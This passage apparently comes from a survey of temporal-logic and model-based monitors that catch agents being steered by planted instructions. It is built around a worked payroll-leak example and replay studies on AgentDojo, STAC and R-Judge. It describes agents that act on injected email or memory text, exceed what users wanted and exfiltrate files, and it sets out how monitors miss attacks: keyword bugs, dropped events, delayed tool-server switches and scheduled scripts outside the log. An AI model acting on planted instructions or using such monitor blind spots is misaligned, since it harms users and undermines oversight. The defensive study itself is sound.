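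A hyperproperty is a requirement on a set of traces. A well-known example is non-interference, which for secret data requires that changing the secret doesn't change what an outsider can observe. For planted text, the requirement is reversed, so changing what outsiders write should not change what the agent does with confidential files. HyperLTL can express such requirements because it extends LTL with "for every trace" and "there exists a trace".

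A simple version of the rule for agents is that any two runs with the same user messages must send confidential files to the same addresses. Stucki and colleagues show that a monitor can detect when a system violates similar rules, because two conflicting runs prove the violation. The monitor generally cannot confirm that the system satisfies such a rule, because a conflicting run might still appear.

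Two problems make this version hard to use with agents. Users rarely send exactly the same messages twice, so the monitor would seldom have two runs to compare. For example, the running example and its harmless twin don't qualify because the user's first message differs. Language models also usually generate text partly at random, so two runs can differ even when their inputs are identical. A conflict between two runs might therefore come from chance rather than the planted text.

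A less strict version allows for randomness. It requires every run to have a matching run with no text from outsiders, in which the agent sends the same emails at the same points. A monitor that only observes runs can never settle this rule, because a missing match might appear later, and even if every run so far has a match, the next one might not.

Stucki and colleagues prove a general result that covers this case. It concerns rules of the form "for every trace there exists another such that the two always match", where the two traces are compared one event at a time. Such a rule is unmonitorable exactly when some event doesn't match itself and every event has at least one possible match. The agent rule meets both conditions. An event with an outsider's text can't match itself, because the other run must contain no such text, and any event could be matched by one with the same email and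 no outsider's text.

When monitoring is possible, it often needs much more storage than checking traces one at a time. *The Complexity of Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2021) explains that the monitor has to keep the traces it has seen and repeatedly check the growing collection. By contrast, a monitor for the linked payroll rule needs to store only two sets of addresses. In *Monitoring Hyperproperties*, Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues (2018) save memory by storing the shared openings of traces only once. They study monitors that receive a fixed number of traces in parallel and monitors that receive them one after another. *Efficient Monitoring of Hyperproperties using Prefix Trees* (2021) describes a monitor that also returns the traces that prove its verdict, which would help an investigator compare the two runs.

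Knowledge of the system can make some of these rules monitorable. Stucki and colleagues study a privacy requirement that a program should collect an input only if it can affect the result. In one example, a program takes two numbers and always returns the first. Suppose a monitor observes that the inputs (1, 1) and (1, 2) both give 1. These runs alone don't rule out that the second number matters in some other run. With information about which outputs the program can produce, the monitor can detect that the program breaks the requirement. Their prototype gets this information by analysing the program's code while monitoring it.

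The payroll question is also about whether an input can affect the result, but a large language model is too hard to describe in this way for the same kind of analysis to work. The alternative is to rerun the agent without the suspicious text, which goes beyond observing the original trace.

Other methods replace the comparison with a check on a single trace. *Efficient Monitoring of Hyperproperties using Prefix Trees* lists several techniques that enforce non-interference by tracking how data depends on other data. The linked payroll rule is a crude form of this. It checks whether the address appeared in untrusted text before the agent saved it, but not whether the text caused the agent to save it. The rule can fire when the email made no difference, for example if the agent had already planned to save the same address. It can also miss a planted instruction that mentions no address, such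 as a request to send the payroll file to "the previous bookkeeper", whose address the agent then finds in the user's own contacts.

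## How many deferred attacks do temporal monitors catch in recorded runs?

Kekatos and colleagues tested how many attacks their rules catch by replaying recorded attacks through a monitor, without running a live agent. The recordings came from three public collections, AgentDojo, STAC and R-Judge. The rules flagged about 70% of the attacks in AgentDojo and STAC and 24% of the unsafe records in R-Judge, but few of those alarms depended on anything earlier in the trace. The collections also don't record which session an event belongs to, so the figures are weak evidence of how well the rules catch harm that crosses sessions.

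### Five rules and three collections

Kekatos and colleagues wrote five general rules in MFOTL, one for each type of risky action:

- destroying something, such as deleting a file or cancelling an order
- removing a protection, such as disabling an alarm
- committing money
- sending or sharing data
- changing settings or operating a device

Like the first payroll rule, each of these requires an earlier approval.

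A program sorts tools into types by looking for keywords in their names. A tool called "send_money" counts as committing money, and a tool with "approve" or "confirm" in its name counts as an approval. The original approval keywords included "ack", for "acknowledge", which also matches "invite_user_to_slack", so inviting someone to Slack counted as an approval and silenced every later alarm in that run. Fixing this and a similar error with read-only tools raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1%.

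AgentDojo (2024) gives an agent ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: banking, workplace chat on Slack, travel and office work. The attacker hides an instruction in a tool result, such as an email or a calendar entry. AgentDojo includes about 36,700 recorded runs and labels each attacked run by whether the attacker succeeded. Kekatos and colleagues focused on 6,680 attacked runs of GPT-4o, and the attacker succeeded in 1,931 of them.

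STAC (2025) contains 483 attack chains. In each one, the agent makes several tool calls that look harmless individually, then a harmful final call. R-Judge (2024) contains 571 agent records, 301 unsafe and 270 safe, and tests whether a judge can tell them apart.

| Collection | What counts as a detection | Detected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (GPT-4o) | A rule fires anywhere in a run where the attack succeeded | 1,354 of 1,931 | 70.1% |
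| STAC | A rule fires on the harmful final call | 347 of 483 | 71.8% |
| R-Judge | A rule fires anywhere in an unsafe record | 71 of 301 | 23.6% |

Detection rates on AgentDojo varied widely around the average. The rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks in banking, 63.9% on Slack, 62.9% in office work and 16.5% in travel. Across the 22 models with recorded runs, detection ranged from 48.4% to 91.7%. Kekatos and colleagues also tried four ways of assigning tools to types, and detection ranged from 69.0% to 79.9% on AgentDojo and from 61.7% to 73.1% on STAC, depending on which they used.

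They attribute the 136 missed STAC chains to final actions outside the five types, such as editing a spam rule or a calendar entry. But at least one miss, the deletion described earlier, happened because the monitor treated the action as approved. Most unsafe records in R-Judge involve harmful text, such as privacy leaks, false information or dangerous advice, which these rules can't detect.

### Why most of the alarms ignore history

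The rule for sending data fires if the agent sends something without prior approval. No approval ever occurs in AgentDojo, because the user sends one message at the start of each run and the agent then works alone, and none of the 68 tools in these runs is an approval tool. The rule therefore fires whenever the agent sends something. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of keywords would give the same verdicts without temporal logic.

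Approvals are almost as rare in the other collections. Judging by tool names, they occur in 6 of the 483 STAC chains and 2 of the 571 R-Judge records. A search of the users' messages in STAC found clear permission in 39 chains, but the permission came before the harmful call in only 3.

The same thing would happen in the payroll example. Suppose the agent saves the task with a tool called "write_file" and sends the payroll file with one called "send_email". The keyword "write_" belongs to the type for changing settings, so one rule would fire at event 4, the planting step, and another at event 12. Both rules would also fire at the same events in the harmless twin, so despite the seemingly perfect result, the alarm at event 4 would show only that the agent had written a file.

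Two further rules do depend on history. Kekatos and colleagues illustrate the first with two banking runs that contain the same three calls: the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the legitimate run, the payee's account number appears in the past transactions. In the attack, it appears only in the text of an email. The violation is:

```
transfer(p) and not once known_payee(p)
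```

This rule caught 70.0% of the successful banking attacks, compared with 79.2% for the general rule about money. The second rule, which flags emails to recipients who have never appeared in a contact field, caught 39.2% of the successful office attacks, compared with 42.5% for the general rule about sending. The extra condition can only remove alarms, so its benefit is fewer false alarms on harmless runs. It also depends on records that an attacker may be able to fake.

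The payee rule is closer to what catching deferred harm requires, because it compares a value in the current call with values from earlier events. But it is more like the triggering rule for the payroll example than the linked rule, because it checks whether the payee is familiar, not whether an earlier step set up the payment.

### How early the alarm comes

Kekatos and colleagues also recorded when a rule first fired in each attack.

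| First alarm | Successful AgentDojo attacks | STAC chains |
|---|---|---|
| Before the final harmful call | 52.4% | 11.8% |
| At the final harmful call | 17.7% | 61.5% |
| Never | 29.9% | 26.7% |

When an alarm on AgentDojo came before the harmful call, the median lead was one tool call and the longest was 13. Early alarms are rarer on STAC because the harm in each chain is concentrated in the last call. An alarm at the harmful call could still be soon enough for a gate, which checks each call before the tool carries it out, but the recordings can't show what the agent would have tried after a blocked call.

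A warning one call before the harm is late for a deferred attack. In the payroll example, it would come at event 11, when the agent opens the payroll file, two sessions after it saved the task.

The 52.4% also includes runs no matter how early the alarm came. Suppose a user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the agent then reads an email with instructions to pay the attacker as well. The rule about money fires on the bill payment, before the harmful call, so the run counts as an early detection even though the alarm had nothing to do with the attack.

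*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) gives a monitor credit only if its first flag falls inside a "harm window". The window opens when the agent first commits to anything harmful and closes at the first tool call made once the agent has committed to the attacker's overall goal. In one example, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and mails the stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68. A first flag at message 25 counts as timely, one at message 1 as early and one at message 71 as late.

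The definition is harder to apply to the payroll leak because saving the task could count as only a first harmful commitment or as a commitment to the whole goal. In the first case, the window runs from event 4 to event 12, and both the planting rule and the linked rule would fire in time. In the second, the window opens and closes at event 4, because saving the task is itself a tool call. A gate that blocked the email at event 12 would then count as late, even though no file had left the company. A benchmark for deferred harm would need to close the window at the triggering step.

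Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations based on language models on about 6,200 mostly synthetic transcripts. In one group of attacks, the user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests. When the monitors could flag at most 10% of harmless runs, most configurations caught between 78% and 96% of these attacks. But the first flag fell inside the window in only 14% to 50% of them. Nearly all the other first flags were early, often on preparatory steps that caused no harm themselves. In prompt-injection attacks, where the window is typically two messages long, the best configuration flagged 94.9% in time.

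The start of the window is partly a matter of judgement. For the split-up requests, a language model marked where the window starts. When a different model labelled 40 of the transcripts, the two models marked the same message in 67.5% of them.

### ContrAgent's results on the same collections

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent, their contract-based monitor, on AgentDojo and R-Judge. On AgentDojo, ContrAgent treats a value as untrusted if it appeared in a tool result and the user didn't mention it. It blocks a call that would change something, such as sending an email or making a payment, if the target is untrusted and isn't one of the task's legitimate targets. In recorded runs from 22 models, this reduced the attack success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%.

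ContrAgent stopped about 71% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Kekatos and colleagues flagged almost the same share, 70.1%, but in a different set of runs. The main difference on AgentDojo is that ContrAgent raised far fewer alarms on harmless tasks.

It could do this because it had more information than the five rules of Kekatos and colleagues, which had only the names of the tools and the order of the calls. Xiao and colleagues took each task's legitimate targets from AgentDojo's reference solution and from the simulated environment. In the payroll example, this would be like telling the monitor in advance that only the accountant may receive the file. A company might be able to list the legitimate targets for a fixed procedure, but a personal assistant that receives new requests every day has no reference solution.

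A second version of ContrAgent learned its rules from the recorded attacks and reduced their success rate to 1.7%. Xiao and colleagues present this figure only as a diagnostic because they tested this version on the same attacks.

In 82% of the attacks that ContrAgent missed, the agent made no harmful tool call, for example because the attack only distracted it or changed its written answer. In the other 18%, the injected text led the agent to make a harmful call with legitimate values. A deferred attack could also do this, for instance by having the agent send the right file to a real colleague who shouldn't see it.

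The gap is much larger on R-Judge, where Xiao and colleagues report an F1 score of 91.8% for ContrAgent, and the counts from Kekatos and colleagues work out to about 34%. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of unsafe records that the monitor flags. ContrAgent had a precision of 97.0% and a recall of 87.0%. A monitor that flagged every record would have an F1 score of 69%, so F1 scores on this collection look more impressive than they are.

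The two sets of rules again drew on different information. Xiao and colleagues derived their contracts from R-Judge's list of risk types. ContrAgent can also search the text of messages and tool results for patterns, whereas the five general rules check only action types. Kekatos and colleagues concluded that rules about the structure of a trace can't cover most of R-Judge. Xiao and colleagues' result suggests that pattern rules written for a known list of risks can cover much more of it, but doesn't show how well those rules would handle risks missing from the list.

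The ContrAgent team also has a commercial interest in the approach. Two of the paper's three authors list Sponsio Labs as an affiliation, and the software grew out of that company's open-source monitor. Two of the replay study's authors, including Kekatos, work at another company, Clone Systems, but the monitors they tested come from academic groups.

### Language models as judges

Detectors based on language models don't need rules, and some stop more attacks than ContrAgent. On GPT-4o under AgentDojo's main attack, Xiao and colleagues report that ContrAgent reduced the attack success rate from 47.7% to 11.1%. According to AgentDojo's published figures, the rate fell to 7.95% with a classifier that looks for injected text and to 6.84% with a language model that removes unneeded tools before the agent starts. The classifier also stopped many legitimate tasks.

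None of these runs was built to separate an early step from a later one. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing deferred harm. It contains 1,000 synthetic runs, 503 safe and 497 unsafe, with an average of nine turns. Some have two episodes. In the set-up episode, the agent obtains something reusable, such as a permission or a tool result. In the later exploit episode, the danger comes from that material, with no new trigger. The agent acts on the material in the unsafe version and refuses or checks first in the safe version.

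The judges read each complete run and label it safe or unsafe. GPT-5.4 had the best F1 score, 76.7%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 75.0%. Small models trained to filter unsafe content did much worse, and one, Qwen3Guard, flagged almost none of the unsafe runs.

The best judges labelled nearly all of ATBench's delayed-trigger runs correctly. GPT-5.4 got 96% of them right, compared with 84.6% of all unsafe runs, and AgentDoG, a small model trained on agent traces, got 98%. QwQ-32B and Llama Guard 4 each got only 10%. This subset seems to contain only unsafe runs, because Qwen3Guard, which labels nearly everything safe, scored zero on it. The 96% therefore measures how often GPT-5.4 flagged these runs, not whether it could tell them from safe versions. Across the whole benchmark, it wrongly flagged about 40% of the safe runs.

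Both episodes also belong to one conversation, so the judge's input includes the set-up as well as the exploit. In the payroll example, a judge given only the last session would lack that context.

In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) found in controlled experiments that language models checking logs against precise rules about the order of events became less accurate as the relevant events moved further apart and as the number of rules grew. They also had language-model agents deliver packages by truck, prepare meals in a text game and carry out simulated science experiments under rules of this kind, and compared two ways of checking the logs. In the first, a language model judged the logs directly. In the second, a language model only labelled each event, and a program applied an LTL formula to the labels. With the second method, even small models matched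 or beat much larger models acting as judges.

This is encouraging for detecting deferred harm, because the program's accuracy depends on the labels and not on the gap between events. But none of the logs came from an attack. Alamdari and colleagues also determined the correct answers by running the same LTL method on perfect labels. Their scores measure how well each method applies a given rule, not whether the rule would catch an attacker.

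### Detectors that add up weak signals

Another approach is to give each event a suspicion score and add up the scores over the run. The hope is that several mildly suspicious events will together reveal an attack that no single event would. Corll (2026), in *Amplify, Don't Create*, tested this with a running total called CUSUM:

```
new total = max(0, old total + score − baseline)
```

The baseline is the median score of events in harmless runs. If the baseline is 0.43 and a single event must score 0.50 to trigger an alarm, four consecutive events that each score 0.48 would not trigger it. But each event exceeds the baseline by 0.05, so together they raise the total to 0.20.

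Corll measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless run. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. On nine attacks and 40 harmless runs, scoring single events gave an AUC of 0.77 and the running total gave 0.86. But these attacks tended to contain one clearly suspicious event, and taking the highest score in each run did about as well as adding up the scores.

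In a harder test, Corll inserted four mild instructions into each run and compared their effect with that of harmless insertions. When the instructions led the agent to copy a code repository to an attacker, the increase in the total had an AUC of 0.71, based on only four attacks. With a wider range of actions, including file downloads, the AUC fell to 0.17. The underlying detector had given harmful and harmless actions almost the same scores, so there was little difference to add up.

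This kind of detector would probably miss the payroll leak, because saving a task is routine and would get a routine score. Even if event 4 raised the total slightly, any later event with a score below the baseline would lower it again, and an agent in regular use might produce hundreds of events before the task ran. The monitor for the linked rule, by contrast, keeps *r* in its list of unconfirmed addresses however many events follow.

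A detector can also learn what normal behaviour looks like and flag departures from it. *TrustShiftProbe* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) studied tool servers that behave normally for a set number of calls and then become malicious. These attacks succeeded 69.5% of the time on average, and a defence that compared each answer with the server's earlier behaviour reduced this to 42.7%. One such attack happened outside the laboratory in 2025, when a published email tool for agents worked properly through fifteen versions before an update began secretly copying messages to an outside address. A temporal rule would have no planting step to refer to in these attacks, because every event before the switch is benign.

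### Attacks that cross sessions

A literature search in December 2026, which was not exhaustive, found no study that tested temporal-logic rules on attacks planted in one session and triggered in another. The detection rates above come from runs that Chu would class as instantaneous or session-persistent.

At least two benchmarks are suitable for testing monitors. CarryoverBench, described earlier, has separate planting and triggering sessions. *MemoryDojo* (2026) gives an agent a series of tasks, one per session, and updates its memory after each. The attacker's text appears once, in a tool result, and at least one more session always follows. The benchmark checks separately whether the attacker's goal was achieved in each session, so replaying the runs through a monitor could measure how long before the harm a rule fired.

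The closest relevant result comes from *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026), which describes a monitor that keeps its own record of where each value came from. A value from an untrusted source stays untrusted when the agent uses it in a later turn, even if the memory software has rewritten the surrounding text. In tests on eight models, agents without a defence fetched a poisoned value and acted on it in 61.7% of episodes, while no attacks succeeded with the monitor. The linked payroll rule depends on the same kind of record, but these tests covered several turns of a task, not a gap of days between sessions.

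The five existing general rules react mostly to the type of action, so a longer gap between the planting and triggering steps should probably make little difference to them. They would probably flag an email at the triggering step as often as they do now, and they would still flag harmless emails too. Rules that connect the two steps should be more selective, but they could miss an attack if the agent rewrote an address before saving it. A useful test would therefore include a harmless version of each attack run and report separately how often each rule fired at the planting step and at the triggering step.

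## How often do monitors fire on harmless multi-step plans?

People use agents partly so they can ask for something once and have it done later. Such a plan has an early step that stores something and a later step that acts on it, as a deferred attack does. In the opening case from Xu and colleagues, an outsider's email asks for a "weekly tracking" task, which would look normal in most people's task lists.

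| Ordinary work | Early step | Later step | Facts that would show it is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled report | The agent saves a weekly task. | The agent emails a confidential file. | The user named the recipient. |
| Saved preference | The agent notes in memory that invoices go to a new address. | The agent sends an invoice there. | The preference came from the user, not from a document. |
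| Draft sent later | The agent stores a draft. | The agent sends it while the user is away. | The user approved the text and the recipient, and nobody has changed either since. |
| Backup, then deletion | The agent copies a folder to another drive. | The agent deletes the originals. | The copy is complete, the drive belongs to the user, and the user asked for the deletion. |

A monitor without the facts in the last column can't distinguish these plans from attacks. In the running example, only the triggering rule can fire on the harmless twin, and it fires at event 12 unless the monitor counts the user's request at event 1 as approval of *r*. A monitor that counts only approval-tool calls as approval would miss this request and fire again every Monday.

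The planting rule also fires in the harder case, where the accountant emails to request the file. If the user confirms later, the alarm has already fired. The rule would need an exception, for instance for addresses already in the user's contacts.

### Firing rates in the replay study

Kekatos and colleagues also replayed 123 harmless AgentDojo runs of GPT-4o, each with one user task and no injected text. At least one of their five general rules fired in 36 runs, or 29.3% (95% interval 22.0% to 37.8%). The rate was 79.2% in banking, 21.7% in office work, 15.4% on Slack and 11.1% in travel. Across 22 models, the overall rate ranged from 16.7% to 34.8%.

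Banking has the highest false-alarm rate because its legitimate tasks often involve moving money, which is also what the attackers want. The rate is low in travel, but the rules also caught only 16.5% of successful attacks there. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the general rules could help select runs for human review but fire too often to serve as a gate.

Nobody reran the tasks with the flagged calls blocked, so the study doesn't show how many the agent could still have finished. The runs are also short, and none has a gap of days between steps. The study therefore measures false alarms on ordinary agent work, and the rate for deferred plans could be higher or lower.

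### What tying a rule to data gained

Kekatos and colleagues compared two of the general rules with versions that also check the recipient's history. The likelihood ratio in the last column is the detection rate divided by the benign firing rate. A ratio of 2 means the rule is twice as likely to fire on a successful attack as on a harmless run, and a ratio of 1 means an alarm does not help distinguish the two.

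| Setting | The rule fires on | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | any unapproved transfer | 79.2% | 44.0% | 1.80 |
| Banking | a transfer to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% | 2.92 |
| Office work | any unapproved sending of data | 42.5% | 15.2% | 2.79 |
| Office work | an email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% | 3.61 |

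The banking rates here are for single rules, so they are lower than the 79.2% of harmless banking runs that triggered at least one of the five rules.

The GPT-4o samples are small. The payee rule fired on 6 of 25 harmless banking runs, compared with 11 for the broader rule, and the recipient rule fired on 5 of 46 office runs, compared with 7. Kekatos and colleagues therefore pooled harmless runs from many models, 700 in banking and 1,376 in office work, and applied McNemar's test, which uses only the runs where two rules disagree and calculates how likely a split that lopsided would be by chance. In all 75 disagreements in banking and all 37 in office work, only the broader rule fired, giving p-values of 5.3 × 10⁻²³ and 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹.

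These p-values are less informative than they seem. The narrower rule can only remove alarms, so the two rules could differ in only one direction. The pooled runs also repeat the same tasks with different models and defences, so they aren't independent. The effect size is more useful, with the firing rate falling by about 11 percentage points in banking and 3 in office work.

When both narrower rules were used in the full set of five, the firing rate across all four settings fell only from 29.0% to 24.2%. Many harmless runs that no longer set off one rule still set off another.

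### Monitors that know more about the task

ContrAgent, the contract-based monitor from Xiao and colleagues, had a false-positive rate of only 0.8% on AgentDojo, but it received each task's legitimate targets in advance.

Xiao and colleagues also replayed recorded runs from SOPBench, which tests whether customer-service agents follow written procedures. ContrAgent wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the safe runs for 19 of 23 models, and the worst rate was 4.5%, for Llama-3.1-8B. But the contracts came from the same procedures that determine which runs are safe. The low rates therefore show that the contracts represent those procedures well, but provide little evidence about false alarms in work that has no written procedure.

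*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor on attacks and matched harmless cases. In one attack, a user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, but an injected instruction leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into the report. The monitor tracks which files the agent used to make each new file and compares the result with the user's restriction. It raised false alerts on 5 of 120 harmless cases (4.2%) and caught 107 of 120 violations.

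When Hossain and colleagues removed the comparison with the user's restriction, false alerts rose to 12.5%, and detection of violations that depended on earlier steps fell from 86.2% to 37.5%. The comparison therefore improved both figures, whereas the narrower rules of Kekatos and colleagues reduced false alerts but also detected fewer violations.

Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, report false alarm rates of 2.3% and 5.0% on two collections of coding-agent runs. They applied the same rules to every run but took the permitted files and network hosts from each task's description. Of the 74 false alarms, 50 came from edits to protected files that the task hadn't requested and 7 from contact with undeclared hosts. Sistla and colleagues consider these 57 justified, since a user might well want to know about such actions. The other 17 came from reads of sensitive files,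 for example when the agent searched the whole disk for a word and opened every file on the way. Every action in these runs took place in the foreground, so the rates don't show whether the monitor would fire on a harmless scheduled job.

### How many alarms would be true

Most of a monitor's alarms can be false even if it rarely fires on harmless runs, because harmless runs greatly outnumber attacks. The table shows the expected results for 100,000 runs if attacks succeed in one run in a thousand and the monitor detects 70.1% of those attacks. The one-in-a-thousand rate is an assumption, because nobody knows how often attacks succeed against agents in ordinary use.

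| | 29.3% benign firing | 0.8% benign firing |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a successful attack | 100 | 100 |
| Attacks flagged | 70 | 70 |
| Harmless runs flagged | 29,271 | 799 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 0.24% | 8.1% |

With the general rules, about one alarm in 418 is true. At a firing rate of 0.8%, the figure is about one in 12.

The same result follows more directly from the likelihood ratio. The odds of an attack before any alarm are 1 to 999, and an alarm multiplies them by the ratio. Raising the payee rule's ratio from 1.80 to 2.92 therefore increases the share of true alarms only from 0.18% to 0.29%. For half of all alarms to be true at the same attack and detection rates, the monitor could fire on only about 0.07% of harmless runs. If attacks succeeded in one run in 100,000, even a monitor that fired on 0.8% of harmless runs would raise more than a thousand false alarms for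 every true one.

If a company's agents complete 1,000 runs a day, the general rules would raise about 293 alarms, of which fewer than one on average would be true. In a user study by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers with a full log took a median of 38.6 seconds per decision. At that speed, reviewing 293 alarms would take just over three hours a day, while reviewing the nine alarms raised at a firing rate of 0.8% would take about six minutes. Those reviewers approved 32.5% of unsafe requests, even though half of the requests they saw were unsafe. Someone who sees one real attack in 418 alarms would probably be less attentive.

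A monitor that follows an agent for months to catch deferred harm effectively has one very long run to check, and that run is almost certain to contain a false alarm. Alarms per day or per sensitive action would therefore measure the burden on reviewers better than the share of runs with an alarm.

### Narrower rules

Adding conditions to a rule removes false alarms, but the rule then misses any attack that the extra conditions exclude. In banking, the payee rule avoided nearly half of the false alarms and missed a further 9% of successful attacks.

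Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured a similar trade-off when data changes between an agent's decision and its action. For example, an agent might decide to publish a data snapshot because it has passed validation. If someone then adds an audit note, publishing is still safe, but if the snapshot fails a new validation, it isn't. A check that blocked the action if anything in the system had changed stopped 100% of the actions that were still safe. Another, which blocked it if that record had changed, stopped 80%. A third check, which tested only the conditions that made the action safe, stopped none of them.

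All three checks prevented every unsafe action under the conditions the benchmark declared. But when Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that the third check's conditions didn't cover, it missed all five.

The payroll task could also trigger false alarms. A rule that requires a new confirmation after any edit to the task file would interrupt the user even when the agent only moves the report to Tuesdays. Requiring confirmation only when the recipient changes would avoid that interruption, but it would miss an edit that replaced the payroll file with one containing everyone's bank details.

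### Ranking alarms

Reviewers could instead keep the broad rules and read only the most informative alarms. Of the general rules in the replay study, the one about destructive actions has the highest likelihood ratio, 3.91. If the company reviewed only that rule's alarms, it would have about 41 to read each day instead of 293. But the rule fires on only 15.9% of successful attacks, so reviewers would miss most of the attacks that the full set flags.

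A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but makes a monitor miss more of what it should catch. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) describes a monitor that looks for software agents stuck in loops. At a threshold that produced no false alarms on the test runs, it caught 11.3% of failures. These were failed tasks rather than attacks, but a threshold for attacks would involve the same trade-off between false alarms and missed detections.

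Ranking alarms doesn't interrupt the agent, but a low-ranked alarm may wait a long time for a reviewer. The delay matters less for an alarm at the planting step. In the payroll example, someone could review the saved task any time before Monday, but after an alarm at event 12, someone would have to decide immediately to stop the email.

### Asking the user

The user often knows the missing fact, such as whether *r* is the accountant. But frequent questions interrupt work and train people to say yes. In a small study described in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports about agents mishandling files. Some users had turned off prompts because they would otherwise have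 had to answer hundreds per session.

Users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A careful user would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit or fatigue rather than trust.

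An experiment by Anthropic provides stronger evidence. Partway through a coding session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had less to lose because they weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product. Still, the decline within sessions is what one would expect from fatigue.

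In the study by Hossain and colleagues, people approved 55.0% of unsafe requests with a conventional prompt and 24.2% with a prompt that stated the combined effect of the earlier steps and the pending one. With the second prompt, the median decision time rose from 16.3 to 33.2 seconds, and approvals of harmless requests fell from 91.7% to 85.8%. Most of the reduction in unsafe approvals came from extra information. Showing the exact details of the pending action reduced them to 43.3%, and adding the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps reduced them to 32.5%. The further reduction from stating the combined effect, compared with a plain log of the same facts, could have been due to chance.

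Asking fewer questions should also help. Under the linked rule, the software could ask about *r* once, soon after the agent saves the task, and the answer would cover every later Monday. *Options, Not Clicks* describes permissions with a defined scope, such as allowing email only to company addresses. A broader permission reduces the number of questions further, but it also allows any attack within its scope.

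### A second check by a model

A language model could review the monitor's alarms before they reach a person. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage check, in which a fast first stage errs on the side of blocking and a slower second stage reviews only what the first flags. The second stage reduced false positives from 8.5% to 0.4% of tool calls in real internal use. But in a set of 52 real cases where the agent had exceeded what the user wanted, it raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented.

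If a second model did equally well on the general rules' alarms, which is only a guess, it would reduce the rules' firing rate on benign runs from 29.3% to about 1.4% and their detection rate from 70.1% to about 62%. If one run in a thousand were an attack, about 4% of the remaining alarms would be true. Reviewers would have far less to read, but the monitor would miss about one in nine of the attacks it used to catch.

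At a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per call, a run with 50 checked calls would have an 18% chance of at least one false alarm if errors were independent. In Claude Code, a blocked agent usually tries another approach, and the software involves the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A false alarm therefore tends to cause one retry rather than end the task.

Some model checks are far more disruptive. When Xiao and colleagues had a second model judge every call on SOPBench, the share of permitted tasks that the agent completed fell from 91% to 24%. With ContrAgent, the agent completed 90%, and both methods handled 98% of the forbidden tasks correctly. Clear rules can also help a model check. When Sistla and colleagues gave their policy to a version of Anthropic's check, the check's benign firing rate fell from 35.3% to 14.7% on one collection and from 5.7% to 1.7% on the other,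 but it caught slightly fewer attacks overall (89.2% instead of 91.6%).

Like the monitor, a second model needs more than the final session to tell the payroll attack from its harmless counterpart. Giving it the whole history may not be enough, because Alamdari and colleagues found that accuracy drops over long gaps. The monitor could instead pass on only the events it has linked: where *r* first appeared, when the agent saved the task, and anything the user has said about *r*. The model would then only have to judge whether the user's words amount to consent, although that is the judgement Anthropic's check most often got wrong.

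## What must the trace record, and can the monitor trust it?

To distinguish the harmful payroll task from the harmless version, a temporal rule or a second model needs a record of where the address *r* came from. The software must create that record, carry it from session 1 to session 3, and keep outsiders from altering it.

### Histories that look the same

Ferrando gives an exact test of whether a monitor receives enough information. Let *obs*(τ) be the monitor's view of a trace τ, after the software has dropped some events and fields. Let *b*(τ) be the correct answer to the question behind the rule. The view is sufficient if:

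```
for all possible traces τ and τ′:
  if obs(τ) = obs(τ′), then b(τ) = b(τ′)
```

Ferrando proves that a function from views to correct answers exists exactly when traces with the same view always require the same answer. The condition is necessary because a function gives only one answer for each view. It is sufficient because the function can take any trace that produces the view and return that trace's answer. The proof doesn't show how to compute the function.

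A monitor that starts every session with an empty record fails the test, because session 3 is the same in the harmful trace and the twin. A gate limited to the current session's record could block both emails, which would prevent the leak but also stop the accountant's report.

The test also shows that passing the sets Untrusted and Pending across the boundary is enough to check the linked rule, so the software could delete the old conversation. A different rule, such as one about which files the user has approved for sharing, would need other information.

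Small omissions from the trace can also cause wrong decisions. In one of Ferrando's experiments, an agent needed approval for a particular incident before it could send a report about it. Two monitors together decided all eight reporting requests correctly when they received events from both the approval tool and the reporting tool, labelled by incident. Without the labels, they allowed a report on one incident because the user had approved another. When they received events from the reporting tool alone, they blocked both legitimate reports because the approvals were missing.

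Dropping events can also distort time limits that are measured in events. If a rule accepts an approval from the last six events and the software stops forwarding routine diagnostics, an old approval can still fall within those six.

### Effects that never reach the log

Suppose that at event 4 the agent saves a script instead of a task, and the operating system runs the script every Monday. The script emails the payroll file by itself, so there is no tool call on Monday and no event 12. The trace looks the same whether the script sends the file to *r*, sends it to the accountant or crashes. Ferrando's guarantees cover only operations that pass through an instrumented point.

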